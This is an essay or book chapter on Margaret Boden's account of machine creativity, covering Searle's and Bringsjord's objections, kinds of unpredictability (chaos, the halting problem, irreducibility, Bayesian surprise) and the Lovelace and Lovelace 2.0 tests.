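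Searle's empty-program argument uses a thought experiment called the Chinese Room. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rule book to choose which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones that come in. His replies might convince people outside that he understands Chinese, although he is only matching shapes. Searle concludes that a computer cannot understand anything just by running a program, because it too only matches symbols by rule.

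Boden replies that a running program also makes the computer do things. For example, an instruction to fetch a number from memory is connected to the place where the number is stored, because it makes the machine go there. She thinks some of what a program makes a computer do is the sort of thing that makes understanding possible in people and animals, but she does not claim that a computer could understand in the full sense. Her reply shows that a program's symbols need not be entirely meaningless, though fetching a number is still far from knowing what a benzene ring is.

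The consciousness argument is that creative people need consciousness to evaluate their ideas and to do much of their preparation, and that no computer could be conscious. Boden replies that a machine might evaluate its ideas without being conscious, by applying criteria to them, as AM did in a limited way when it rated its own concepts. Kekulé's story is also a problem for the argument, since he said the ring came to him while he was dozing. *Creative products and creative processes* argues more generally that if some human creativity springs from the subconscious, creative production may not require consciousness. Boden calls the felt quality of experience an unsolved problem, and she thinks the question must stay open partly because we do not clearly understand how to ask it.

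The non-human argument is that calling computers truly intelligent would be a moral absurdity, not just a factual mistake, because we should take into account the interests and opinions only of members of the human or animal community. People often put words such as "thinks" in quotation marks when they write about computers, as Boden does with machine "creativity" in *Creativity in a Nutshell*. If we removed the quotation marks from all such words, she says, we would be inviting computers to join our community and would have to respect their goals and judgements. Someone who called a program a real artist might then have to consider its opinion of its own pictures, and perhaps give it a reason before deleting them.

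This is why she calls the last question a moral and political choice. We could know exactly how a machine works and what it can do, and still have to decide whether to make that commitment. She thinks nobody can make the decision in advance.

But this choice seems to be about moral status rather than creativity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boden was later willing to call natural phenomena such as evolution creative, and nobody thinks we owe evolution any respect for its goals. She could say that evolution is creative only in a looser sense, but then being "really" creative would require more than producing things that are new, surprising and valuable, and she would need to explain what else it requires.

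### Bringsjord's inference from the last question to the first

Selmer Bringsjord, an American philosopher and AI researcher, objected to Boden's claim that a "no" to the last question leaves her other answers standing. In *Lady Lovelace Had It Right*, another of the commentaries on her *Precis*, Bringsjord (1994) answered "no" to whether computers could really be creative, and "No, not really" to whether computational ideas help us understand human creativity. He thought it obvious that computers could appear to be creative and to recognise creativity, since we can easily imagine machines that write novels like Balzac's or symphonies to rival Beethoven's. He imagined a machine rivalling Beethoven by 2005.

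His own reason for denying that computers could be creative was a version of the consciousness argument:

1. Creativity requires consciousness in the sense that there is something it is like to be the creator.
2. No computer could be conscious in this sense.
3. Therefore no computer can be creative.

Bringsjord supported the first step by arguing that someone writing a sophisticated story has to adopt the characters' points of view, and that nobody can adopt a point of view without having one.

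Even if this is right about fiction, it does not cover creativity in general, since a mathematician can prove a theorem without adopting anybody's point of view. It may also be wrong about fiction, because adopting a character's point of view might only mean keeping track of what the character knows and wants. Language models can now write a scene in which one character misunderstands another, yet most people in the United States do not believe that AI is conscious, according to a survey that Pearson and colleagues cite. Bringsjord could reply that such scenes are not sophisticated fiction, but he would have to say what they lack other than consciousness.

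He also appealed to his three years of leading a well-funded project to build a storytelling program with the techniques Boden praised. The project's failure convinced him that no computer could be conscious. The failure is some evidence that those techniques were not good enough for fiction, but it is hardly evidence about consciousness.

Bringsjord used the Chinese Room to connect the last question with the first. He argued that if running a program never produces understanding, then the programs that psychologists write as models of the mind only move symbols around. He doubted that such programs could explain how *Hamlet* came to be. He added that Boden accepts the connection in her last chapter, where she says that on Searle's view computational ideas could "perhaps" explain creativity, but not at a fundamental level.

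Denying that computers could really be creative does not always imply that they cannot teach us about human psychology. That depends on the reason for the denial. If the reason is moral, as in the non-human argument, there is no such implication. We could refuse to admit computers to our community and still learn from them how people think, just as meteorologists learn about storms from programs that produce no rain.

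Bringsjord has a better case if he relies on Searle's argument. If Kekulé had to understand what a ring was before he could see its importance for benzene, and no program can capture that understanding, then no program could fully explain his discovery. But Boden asked whether computational ideas can help, and the rule "consider the negative" does suggest how someone could get from strings to rings, even if a computer that followed the rule would understand neither. Boden never promised a complete explanation, and Bringsjord's "not really" follows only if an explanation has to be complete.

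### Whether Boden's standard is human-centred

*Creativity and AI (2023)*, a conference paper responding to Boden, accuses her of using two standards. She counts a product as creative if it is surprising because of the combination, exploration or transformation that went into it, and she gives examples of AI systems that meet this standard. But she then argues that "real" creativity involves autonomy, intentionality, valuation, emotion and consciousness. The paper objects that this two-part definition is implicitly centred on humans, and recommends giving up the human-centred idea of an agent instead of reserving creativity for people.

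The history of the word gives the objection some support. Bozenhard explains in *Criss-Crossing Creativity* that for much of Western history people attributed creativity to gods rather than humans. The Greeks revered Homer because they thought the Muse spoke through him, and the *Odyssey* begins by asking her to sing. The English word "creativity" apparently dates from 1875, when the historian Adolphus William Ward used it in writing about Shakespeare's poetry.

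Boden could answer that she also judges people by more than their products. Someone who found Pappus's proof by mechanically trying every arrangement of letters would deserve no more credit than Gelernter's program. She could also point out that none of the conditions on her list is unique to humans. Pearson and colleagues report that she was open to the possibility of future conscious AI, and a conscious machine with its own emotions and aims might meet them all.

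This is a good answer to the charge of favouring humans as such, but it also makes explaining why people pass the test harder. According to Pearson and colleagues, Boden argued forcefully that most artists are not usually pursuing conscious intentions when they create. If artists can be creative without such an intention, a program cannot fail merely because it lacks one. Boden could say that the artist is still a conscious person who cares about the finished work. But the requirement would then concern what kind of being the creator is rather than how the idea came about, and she had criticised Gelernter's program for how it reached its proof.

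She could give a more modest answer. Pearson and colleagues say that she regarded "creativity" as a word with many overlapping definitions, and chose one that excludes AI as a working definition. On that view, neither she nor a critic who chooses a wider definition is making a mistake. They could agree about everything a program does and still use the word differently.

Bozenhard's history suggests, however, that such choices depend on beliefs about the facts. People stopped crediting the Muse with the *Odyssey* mainly because they no longer believed she had anything to do with it, not because they had decided to show poets more respect. If people come to call machines really creative, it may likewise be because they have changed their minds about how the machines work. That would make the last question less of a moral and political choice than Boden thought.

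## What unpredictability means, and to whom

Some people think science can never explain creative ideas because those ideas are unpredictable. In *The Creative Mind*, Boden says that anyone who disagrees has to show in exactly what sense creativity is unpredictable. Part of her answer is that science can explain things without predicting them. Darwin explained how new species could arise without trying to say which ones would come next. A doctor may be able to explain a kidney stone that nobody could have foreseen.

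The rest of her answer separates several meanings of "unpredictable". They differ in what a person would need in order to make the prediction.

### Why predictions fail

An event is unpredictable in the strongest sense if nothing determines it. According to quantum physics, as most physicists understand it, an electron can jump from one energy level to another without anything having determined that it would. Nobody could predict an individual jump, however much they knew, although physicists can predict the statistics of many jumps very accurately. Boden thinks such events might trigger some ideas in the brain, but that her account doesn't depend on whether they do.

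Relative randomness matters more for creativity. A style usually leaves some choices open. For example, many words rhyme with "moon", and several notes may suit the same chord. Boden says that something usually determines which option a person picks, but that it has no systematic connection with the style. A poet might choose "June" because of a letter that arrived that morning. Knowing every rule of rhyme and metre would not be enough to predict the word, so the choice is random relative to the style even though it has an ordinary cause.

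Genetic mutations are random in the same way. Some have known chemical causes, but they do not happen because they would help the organism, and this is all the randomness natural selection requires. Programs can easily produce this kind of randomness. Many take their "random" numbers from a formula that always gives the same series from the same starting value. The series is unrelated to harmony, so a music program can use it to choose between two equally good notes.

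Arbitrary choices can also become predictable to people who know the chooser. Dr Johnson complained that nobody but Donne would have compared a good man to a telescope. Nothing in the rules of poetry leads to that comparison, but Donne's readers had learned to expect that sort of thing from him.

Most failures of prediction come from ignorance and complexity. Boden imagines physicists who know your weight, your shoe size, the force of your step and the positions of 97 grains of sand on a rock. They cannot predict exactly where each grain will go when you tread on it, partly because they do not know how your shoe has worn and partly because the calculation is too big. But they can say roughly where the sand will end up, and that no grain will fly five miles into the air.

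People are harder to predict than sand. Nobody knows everything Coleridge had read, or which passages had struck him, so nobody could have predicted the water-snakes in *The Ancient Mariner*. Scholars can still use his notebooks to suggest where the snakes came from. Boden concludes that we will never predict creative ideas in detail, because each person's experience is too particular.

That conclusion does not easily apply to programs. Someone who has a program's code, its data and the starting value for its random numbers knows the equivalent of everything Coleridge ever read. Any remaining unpredictability must come from complication, or from one of the limits that chaos and computation place on prediction.

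### Chance and the mind that uses it

When people say someone made a discovery by chance, they often mean serendipity, which is finding something valuable without looking for it. They may also mean coincidence, an improbable meeting of events with separate causes. Boden uses Fleming's mouldy dish to show that serendipity can occur without coincidence. If his assistants always left dishes uncovered and windows open, and he inspected the benches every day, the mould was bound to turn up sooner or later, so finding it would not have been a coincidence.

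Boden's best example of chance in creative work is a jazz drummer with Tourette's syndrome, which causes sudden, uncontrollable movements. These tics sometimes make his drumsticks produce sounds he did not intend. The tics presumably have causes in his nerves and muscles, but no one could predict them from the music. In a beginner, the same movement would produce only a wrong beat, whereas Boden says that this drummer at worst covers up the sounds and at best builds improvisations on them that he could not otherwise have thought of.

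Chance can also do harm. Coleridge said that a visitor from Porlock interrupted him while he was writing *Kubla Khan*, and the poem stayed short. Boden concludes that accidents help people who have the skill to recognise what an accident is good for and fit it into a style. The legendary monkeys at their typewriters might produce "To be or not to be", but they could not even recognise it as a sentence.

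The skill and the accident can come from different minds or machines. With Karl Sims's pictures, the computer supplied the accidents, and the person choosing among the pictures supplied the skill. By Boden's standard, creativity requires both, but skill matters more, and the program alone didn't have it.

### Chaos without randomness

Until the 1960s, most scientists assumed that slightly better measurements would always give slightly better predictions. *Visual Analysis of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2016) traces the discovery that this is false to a rounding error made by the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. In 1961, to repeat part of a computer weather simulation, he typed in a number from the previous day's printout. The printout showed 0.506, but the computer had used 0.506127, and the two runs soon looked nothing alike.

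A much simpler calculation behaves in the same way. Take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Mathematicians call this rule the logistic map. The table follows two starting numbers that differ by 0.0001:

| Step | First run | Second run | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0220 | 0.0005 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.4755 | 0.0278 |
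| 12 | 0.5542 | 0.1465 | 0.4077 |

The difference grows unevenly, but on average it doubles at each step. Doubling 0.0001 twelve times gives about 0.41, close to the difference in the last row. By then the second run can't be used to predict the first.

The Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate at which such differences grow. For this map it is ln 2, or about 0.693, which means that differences double on average at each step. An error of size δ therefore reaches size ε after about log₂(ε/δ) steps. If we know the starting number to within 10⁻¹⁰, the error grows to the size of the whole range after about 33 steps, since 2³³ is roughly 8.6 billion.

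*How Far Can We Trust Chaos?* (Angelidis, Makris and colleagues, 2025) explains that each extra decimal digit of precision extends the prediction by only about 3.32 steps. Predicting 100 steps takes about 30 digits, and predicting 1,000 steps takes about 301, which is more than anyone can measure for any physical quantity.

This map is unusual because it also has a formula that gives the result of any step directly:

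xₙ = sin²(2ⁿ arcsin √x₀)

Angelidis and colleagues prove that predictions from the formula fail after about as many steps as predictions from repeated calculation, even though the formula skips all the steps in between. The formula multiplies the starting angle by 2ⁿ, so any error in the angle also doubles with every step.

The formula reveals a problem with Boden's definition of chaos. She calls a system "butterfly-unpredictable" if one more decimal place would sometimes lead to a very different outcome, which we can compute only by working through the equations. The logistic map is that sensitive, but the formula gives its outcome without working through every step. Her definition therefore combines two separate obstacles to prediction, sensitivity to small errors and the lack of a shortcut.

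Angelidis and colleagues also found a way to calculate the map without accumulating error. They replace it with an equivalent rule that uses only exact fractions, and convert each result back at the end. They suggest the method could make price forecasts in chaotic economic models reliable. That seems optimistic, because exact arithmetic removes rounding errors but not errors in measuring the economy.

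Some properties of a sequence can be predicted even when its individual values can't. From almost any starting number, the logistic map spends a third of its time below 0.25 and a third above 0.75. We can predict these proportions for a run of a million steps without knowing the starting number. Boden makes the same point about chaos theory in general, which she says has revealed regularities as well as limits.

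Philosophers disagree about what unpredictability chaos adds beyond ordinary ignorance. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, proposes that in a chaotic system, events far enough in the past are almost irrelevant to the probability of what happens now. Suppose we know that the logistic map started between 0.3000 and 0.3001. After 12 steps, this still helps us predict its value, but after 50, the probability that the value is below 0.25 is very close to one third, as it would be if we didn't know the starting range.

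Boden considered whether chaos in the brain might produce creative ideas. It could occasionally shake a person out of a familiar pattern of thought, but she had little evidence that it does. She also doubted it could explain much, because a composer who deliberately tests the limits of harmony needs stable principles to work with.

### What no general method can predict

Chaos prevents us from predicting a system when we don't know its exact starting point. We often do know the starting point of a computer program, but other limits on prediction apply.

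The best known comes from the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to a proof that no program can do this correctly in every case. A modern version goes as follows:

1. Suppose a program H could take the text of any program, along with an input, and always report correctly whether that program stops.
2. Use H to write another program, D. Given the text of a program P, D uses H to find out whether P stops when its input is its own text.
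3. If H reports that P stops, D runs for ever. If H reports that P runs for ever, D stops.
4. Now give D its own text. If D stops, then H must have reported that it runs for ever, and if D runs for ever, H must have reported that it stops.
5. H is wrong in either case, so no such H can exist.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of what a program computes, except properties that all programs have or that none has. One such property is whether a program ever prints the word "ring". For any program P, we can write another that runs P silently and then prints "ring". The new program prints the word only if P stops, so a method that could always tell whether a program will ever print "ring" would also solve the halting problem.

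These theorems rule out a single method that works for all programs, but they do not show that any particular program is unpredictable. A program that prints "ring" and stops is completely predictable, and we can tell by reading the white-key program that it will never play an F sharp. Programmers can also choose to write only the kinds of program that people know how to analyse.

Strictly speaking, the theorems are about machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a limited number of possible states, so if it runs long enough without stopping or receiving new input, it must repeat a state and then loop. We could in principle wait for that to happen, but this is impractical because even 300 bits of memory allow about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, more than the usual estimates of the number of atoms in the observable universe.

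A process is computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome much faster than running it. Some cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a fixed rule, are not irreducible. In rule 90, for example, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If the row starts with one black cell, we can tell without running the rule that exactly two cells will be black after 1,024 steps, because the pattern matches the odd numbers in Pascal's triangle.

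Rule 110 is hardly more complicated. A cell becomes white if it and its neighbours are all the same colour, or if only the left neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes black. Yet with a suitable starting row, rule 110 can carry out any computation that a computer can. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has suggested that irreducible systems in nature explain why complex systems are so hard to model.

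Wolfram's suggestion is less discouraging than it sounds, because people seldom need every detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, replaced cellular automata with coarser ones that reproduce large-scale behaviour but ignore small-scale detail. They found that an irreducible process can be predictable at the coarser level. According to *Prediction* (2010), this works even for rule 110. *Prediction* also gives the example of an office, where the path of each molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions but people can still predict the temperature of the room.

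Emergence is the appearance of large-scale patterns in a system of simple parts. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau used the lack of a shortcut to define one kind. A large-scale fact is weakly emergent if it follows from the facts about the parts but can be derived only by simulating the system. In the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a grid, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. One figure of five live cells takes 1,103 steps to settle into a stable or repeating pattern. That number follows entirely from the rules, but people found it by running them.

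*Varieties of Emergence* defines a phenomenon as weakly emergent when truths about it are "unexpected" given the principles that govern the parts. On that definition, the 1,103 steps stop being emergent for anyone who has learned what to expect, whereas on Bedau's they remain emergent as long as simulation is the only way to derive them.

Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that Bedau's definition needs more than a lack of shortcuts, because noise could lack them too. She also requires the large-scale behaviour to be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full list can capture it. Her objection resembles Boden's view of creativity, in which unpredictability also matters only when there is structure.

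### Why noise is improbable but dull

In information theory, the standard measure of how improbable an event is is its surprisal, −log p, where p is the event's probability. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit, so a head from a fair coin has a surprisal of 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 event has 10 bits. *Chance versus Randomness*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that Rudolf Carnap distinguished two conceptions of probability in 1945, one of which concerns evidence or degrees of belief. If p is a degree of belief, the same event can have different surprisals for different people.

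Random noise scores very high on this measure. Suppose a program tosses a fair coin to decide whether each square in a 100 by 100 grid is black or white. Every possible picture has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so each has a surprisal of 10,000 bits. No other way of making such pictures has a higher average surprisal. Yet almost all of them look like the same grey fuzz, and a viewer would lose interest after a few.

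According to *Human Perception of Surprise* (2018), the trouble is treating "unlikely" as if it meant "unexpected". Laurent Itti and Pierre Baldi proposed measuring how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs, a quantity they named Bayesian surprise. The observer starts with a probability for each hypothesis and revises it after seeing the evidence. To calculate the surprise, we multiply each hypothesis's new probability by log₂(new probability ÷ old probability), then add up the results.

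Suppose an observer is 99% sure that a coin is fair and thinks there is a 1% chance that it has two heads. She then sees ten tosses:

| | The sequence HTTHHTHTTH | Ten heads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probability beforehand | 0.097% | 1.1% |
| Surprisal | 10.0 bits | 6.5 bits |
| Her new probability that the coin has two heads | 0% | 91% |
| Bayesian surprise | 0.01 bits | 5.6 bits |

The mixed sequence was less probable, so it has the higher surprisal. But it barely changes her opinion of the coin, whereas ten heads nearly reverse it. Most people would call the ten heads surprising and the mixed sequence unremarkable.

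Some researchers swap the old and new probabilities in the formula, as *Balancing New Against Old Information* (2016) does. The mixed sequence in this example would then have infinite Bayesian surprise, because it rules out the two-headed coin completely. That seems wrong for a result the observer more or less expected.

Some evidence suggests that Bayesian surprise captures part of what interests people. *A probabilistic tour of visual attention and gaze shift computational models* (2016) reports Itti and Baldi's finding that it attracts human attention in moving natural scenes. Programs can use it too. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) describes work from 1995, before the measure had its present name, in which a learning program received a reward for observations that changed its predictions. Such a program gets no further reward for watching noise once it has learned that the noise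 has no pattern.

However, the result depends on which beliefs we count. If the observer's hypotheses are about how a picture was made, another page of noise does not change them. If they are about the colour of each square, seeing the picture takes her from complete uncertainty to complete certainty, and her Bayesian surprise is 10,000 bits. The measure therefore distinguishes interesting events from noise only if someone has first decided which hypotheses matter.

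Both measures fit Boden's improbable combinations much better than her transformations, which produce the deepest kind of surprise, astonishment at an idea that had seemed impossible. If chemists had given ring-shaped molecules a probability of zero, the surprisal of Kekulé's ring would have been infinite, and Bayes's rule, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, could never have raised the zero. Chemists did accept the ring, so either they had given it a little probability all along or they changed their minds in a way the rule does not describe.

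Neither measure includes value. Learning that a coin has two heads is surprising and may be useful, but nobody has created anything.

### A definition with an observer in it

Apart from events that nothing determines, all these kinds of unpredictability depend on who is predicting. We can therefore define unpredictability as the failure of a given observer, with given information, time and computing power, to foresee a system's behaviour at a given level of detail. The claim that a machine is unpredictable is incomplete unless we specify the observer, their resources and the level of detail.

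The logistic map shows how much the answer can vary for a single process:

| What the observer has | What she wants to foresee | Can she? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The starting number to within 10⁻¹⁰ | The value after 20 steps, to within 0.001 | Yes |
| The starting number to within 10⁻¹⁰ | The value after 50 steps | No |
| Only the rule | The share of a long run below 0.25 | Yes, about a third |
| The same program, arithmetic and starting number as a machine running the map | The machine's value after a million steps | Yes, if her copy runs first |

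An experiment in *When more data become less informative* (2026) illustrates the last row. A microcontroller ran the map and recorded 1,000,001 values. A separate calculation with the same precision and order of operations matched them exactly. But the machine rounded every result, so within a few dozen steps its values would have been unrelated to the exact map's. An observer with a copy of the machine could therefore predict its values perfectly, but the copy would be almost no help in predicting the exact map.

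Running a copy of a process counts as prediction only if the copy finishes before the original. If the process is irreducible and already runs on the fastest computer available, an observer who starts a copy at the same moment will get the answer too late. She may still be able to predict an irreducible process if she starts the copy a week earlier or if the original runs slowly. The definition therefore has to mention time as well as computing power.

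Predictability can depend on computing power even when information is plentiful. The decimal digits of π look random to someone who only counts how often each digit appears. For that person, each new digit has a surprisal of about 3.3 bits, but for someone with a program that calculates π, the surprisal is zero. *Universal Relationships in Measures of Unpredictability* (2009) deals with this by defining predictability as the accuracy of the best predictor in a given class, which might contain only very simple machines or every strategy that a computer could follow.

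The choice of class makes a large difference. In *Mechanical Turkeys*, Belot considers agents who try to continue a series of zeros and ones, knowing that its pattern comes from a certain list. If we ignore limits on computing, they can always succeed eventually by going through the list and predicting from the first pattern that fits what they have seen. Belot shows that such strategies are severely limited if a computer must carry them out.

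Measuring accuracy also makes unpredictability a matter of degree. A forecaster who gave a 90% chance of rain before it rained was not certain, but she did much better than someone who tossed a coin. True randomness is the extreme case, in which no observer could improve on the odds, whatever her information or computing power.

Once we fill in the blanks in this definition, whether something is unpredictable no longer depends on anyone's opinion, so unpredictability isn't merely subjective. For example, whether a person working with ten digits of precision can predict the fiftieth step of the logistic map is a fact about arithmetic. People still choose which observer they care about, and for a machine that will often be the engineers who designed it.

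### A pupil and a dice-thrower

People can be creative even when someone else knows what they are about to think of. Boden imagines a parent whose daughter is struggling with a principle in her physics homework. The parent leaves a gadget that uses the principle for her to find, expecting her to play with it and work out the idea herself. If she does, her idea is P-creative, even though her parent planned for her to have it.

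Socrates does much the same in Plato's *Meno*. He asks an uneducated boy to draw a square with twice the area of a given one. The boy first doubles the sides, which makes the area four times as large. Socrates then questions him until he sees that the square drawn on the diagonal is the right size. The answer surprises the boy but not Socrates, who knew it from the start.

These examples show that P-creativity, in Boden's sense, must require an idea to surprise the person who has it, or at least to depart from what that person's way of thinking had led them to expect. If the idea had to surprise everybody, a pupil's discovery would not count as creative when a teacher had foreseen it. The surprise of onlookers matters more for H-creativity, which requires that nobody has had the idea before.

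Boden imagines a psychologist, or a program, that predicts a composer's next symphony. She says the music would be just as beautiful and the composer just as P-creative, but the H-creativity would belong to the predictor. This last claim is doubtful. If the predictor simulated the composer's mind in every detail, a copy of the composer's own thinking produced the symphony first, and it seems odd to credit whoever ran the copy. Her definition leaves it unclear who is H-creative in such a case.

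Unpredictability without creativity is much easier to find. Someone who picks eight white keys by rolling a fair seven-sided die will produce a melody that nobody could have foreseen, with a surprisal of about 22.5 bits, and it may well be new to the world. But the person rolling the die has not explored a style, has no way of telling a good melody from a bad one, and would have written down any of the other 5,764,800 possible melodies just as readily.

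Boden mentions a dice game, usually attributed to Mozart, for composing minuets. In the familiar version, players throw two dice for each of 16 bars and use the total to pick one of 11 alternatives from a table. Even allowing for some duplicate bars, the table yields so many different minuets that players are unlikely ever to hear the same one twice. Players can't predict which minuet they will get, but they can expect it to sound like one because a composer wrote the alternatives for each bar so that any of them would fit.

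## When a machine surprises the people who built it

Players of the dice game can't predict which minuet they will get, but nobody credits the dice with composing it. People more readily credit a machine with creating something when it surprises its designers, who should know best what it will do. Turing cited surprise in his reply to Lovelace, and later writers tried to use designers' inability to explain a machine as a test of whether it can originate anything.

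### Turing's reply to Lovelace

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, considers two variants of Lovelace's claim. The first is that a machine can never do anything really new. He answers that nobody can be certain their own original work did not grow out of what they were taught. The second, which he thinks is better, is that a machine can never take us by surprise. He replies that machines surprised him "with great frequency", mostly because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do. For example, he might assume that two voltages in a circuit were equal, forget that this was an assumption, and be surprised by the result.

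Surprises like these have more to do with Turing's haste than with the machine, and a faulty appliance could have surprised him in the same way. He makes a better point about why people think machines cannot surprise us. Philosophers and mathematicians, he says, tend to assume that a mind that knows a fact also knows all its consequences. Elsewhere in the paper he mentions looking for a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. The conditions determine the answer, 81, but few people see it before trying some numbers. In the same way, every proof that GPT-6 Astra found followed from axioms that mathematicians already accepted.

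Turing expected his critic to reply that the surprise was due to "some creative mental act on my part" and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that this leads back to the argument from consciousness, and that finding something surprising takes just as much of a creative mental act when it comes from a man or a book. This is a fair answer, since a composer still deserves credit for a symphony even if the audience had to do some thinking to be surprised by it. But it does not show that the machine deserves any credit, because a book can surprise its readers with ideas that its author originated. A designer's surprise is more interesting than a reader's because it suggests that nobody had the idea before the machine produced it.

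Even so, the reply does not refute Lovelace, who never claimed that people know the results of their orders in advance.

Turing's remarks on learning machines are harder for her to answer. He proposed writing a simple program, like a child's mind, and then educating it, partly with rewards and punishments. Its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. In ordinary computing, by contrast, the programmer wants a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. Turing thought the teacher's ignorance made it strange to say that machines do only what we know how to order them to do.

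His description fits today's neural networks well. Engineers choose the network's design, data and training procedure, but the training sets billions of numbers that no engineer chose. Checking a few voltages more carefully would not remove the engineers' ignorance.

Turing also suggested a way to think about origination that does not depend on surprise. On Lovelace's view, a person puts an idea into the machine, which responds and then falls silent, like a piano string struck by a hammer. Turing compared this to a small atomic pile, in which the disturbance from one incoming neutron dies away. In a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing, and he asked whether a machine could likewise be "supercritical", so that one idea set off a whole theory. He admitted that this was not a convincing argument, but it does draw attention to what a machine does with an idea. By that standard, AM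 was an interesting case of a process that died away, because its heuristics became less useful as it moved away from sets.

### The Lovelace Test

Selmer Bringsjord held that no computer could be conscious or creative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he and his colleagues called Turing's reply "mysterious" at best and "incompetent" at worst. In their view, computers do things we did not intend because we are not clever or careful enough, or because the hardware fails, and none of this amounts to originating anything. The entry defends Turing on the grounds that people originate something almost every time they talk, since they produce new sentences that suit the occasion. This standard is much lower than Boden's, because she denied that the endless sentences grammar allows are generally creative.

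Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci (2001), in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test*, proposed a stricter standard. As *Creativity and Machine Learning* (2021) states it, an artificial agent A, designed by H, passes the Lovelace Test if and only if:

1. A produces an output, o.
2. The output is not a fluke hardware error but the result of processes that A can repeat.
3. H, or someone with H's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how A produced o by appeal to A's architecture, knowledge-base and core functions.

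The condition about repeatable processes excludes lucky faults, much as Pearson and colleagues exclude the spilt paint. The phrase about someone with H's knowledge ensures that a machine can't pass merely because its designer is tired or forgetful, so Turing's example of the voltages would not count.

The test also depends on whether a machine's builders can explain its output, rather than whether they can predict it. Turing describes a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another one, and he defied anyone to predict its replies from watching it. The program was unpredictable to outsiders, but it would fail the Lovelace Test because Turing knew how it worked.

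Bringsjord gave a simpler example in *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an interview with Mind Matters, a website that defends the view that human minds are exceptional. Suppose a program prints a sonnet at just the right point in a conversation. If a programmer typed in the sonnet beforehand, the person talking to the program may be impressed, but the program fails the test because its developers know where the sonnet came from.

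### Creativity or the designer's ignorance

Two teams could own identical copies of a program that writes melodies. One team wrote the program and understands it. The other arrived at the same code by making random changes and keeping what worked, and doesn't know how it works. Even if both copies print the same melody, the program fails the test relative to the first team and passes relative to the second. If the second team later comes to understand the code, the program fails relative to that team too.

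Bringsjord and colleagues could accept part of this, because they describe the test as requiring an "epistemic relation", or one that concerns knowledge. But they also want a pass to be a sign that the machine originated something, and if a machine originated a melody, that remains true after somebody reads its code.

Bringsjord says that neuroscientists have no idea how John Updike's brain produced a page of *The Witches of Eastwick*, and that machines deserve our attention once we are equally baffled by them. That may be true, but neuroscientists' bafflement is not why people call Updike creative. If they could explain how he wrote the page, he would have been just as creative in writing it.

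Creativity may require that the creator, rather than the designer, be unable to foresee the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Maria Kronfeldner argues that creative ideas must be spontaneous, because someone who foresaw the result at the outset would need no further process to reach it. The schoolgirl with the physics gadget meets this condition even though her parent foresaw her idea.

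Whether neural networks pass too easily depends on what counts as explaining an output. Engineers can list every multiplication that led a language model to a particular word. If that list is an explanation, no network can pass. If an explanation must show why the model wrote this sonnet rather than another, most of what language models write will pass. Bad sonnets will pass too, because none of the three conditions requires novelty or value. So would a network that labels a photograph of a dog as a muffin, if it did so reliably and nobody could explain why.

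Writers on the test have drawn opposite conclusions from this. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) claims that generative models trained without supervision come closer to passing because no expert is behind them. It also requires the system to distinguish itself from its creator and claim the idea as its own. This requirement adds little, since any program can print "this was my idea".

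In *The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl (2014) reports the criticism that nothing can pass the original Lovelace Test. Anyone with the resources to build a system, the criticism goes, could also explain its output given enough time. This includes learning systems, because one can deduce the data needed to produce the output. Turing's ignorant teacher is a good reason to doubt this. Someone can train a network without understanding it, and can know which poems a model learned from without knowing how it wrote a new one.

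George Mappouras, interviewed in Mind Matters (2025), complains that the test does not define how much information a system may receive. If Newton sees an apple fall and concludes that objects attract one another, we call it a discovery, but if a machine reached the same conclusion from enough data about falling objects, we might say it had only extracted a pattern. He would rather find a function that a system cannot perform, give the system information, and check whether it can then perform it.

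Bringsjord himself said in 2020 that the test needed updating for deep learning. He would replace the designers with an ideal observer who has complete knowledge of everything that went into the system, and a machine would pass only if this observer still could not explain its output. This stops a machine from passing just because its designers don't understand it well enough. But the ideal observer could follow every step the program took, so it is hard to see what she could fail to explain. The revision therefore seems to make the test impossible to pass, at least for digital computers.

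### Lovelace 2.0

Riedl's own test does not involve the designer. A human evaluator chooses a type of artefact, such as a story or a painting, and a set of constraints. The system passes if the evaluator is satisfied that its output is of the right type and meets every constraint. A referee who knows the type of artefact can veto a request that would be unrealistic for an average person. In one of Riedl's examples, the evaluator asks for a story in which a boy falls in love with a girl, aliens abduct him, and the girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat.

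The test also produces a score. Each evaluator starts with one constraint and adds another for each new challenge, until the system fails. Riedl calls the score the mean number of challenges passed, but his formula also counts the challenge the system fails. If three evaluators see it fail at their fourth, sixth and eighth challenges, the formula gives 6, although the system passed an average of only 5. Riedl mainly wants to compare systems, since he sets no threshold for declaring one intelligent, and the slip does not affect those comparisons.

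The test still involves surprise, but now the evaluator is the one surprised. A sceptical evaluator can choose constraints that she expects the machine to fail to meet, and she should be surprised if it succeeds. Adding constraints also makes it less likely that the machine can copy an existing story.

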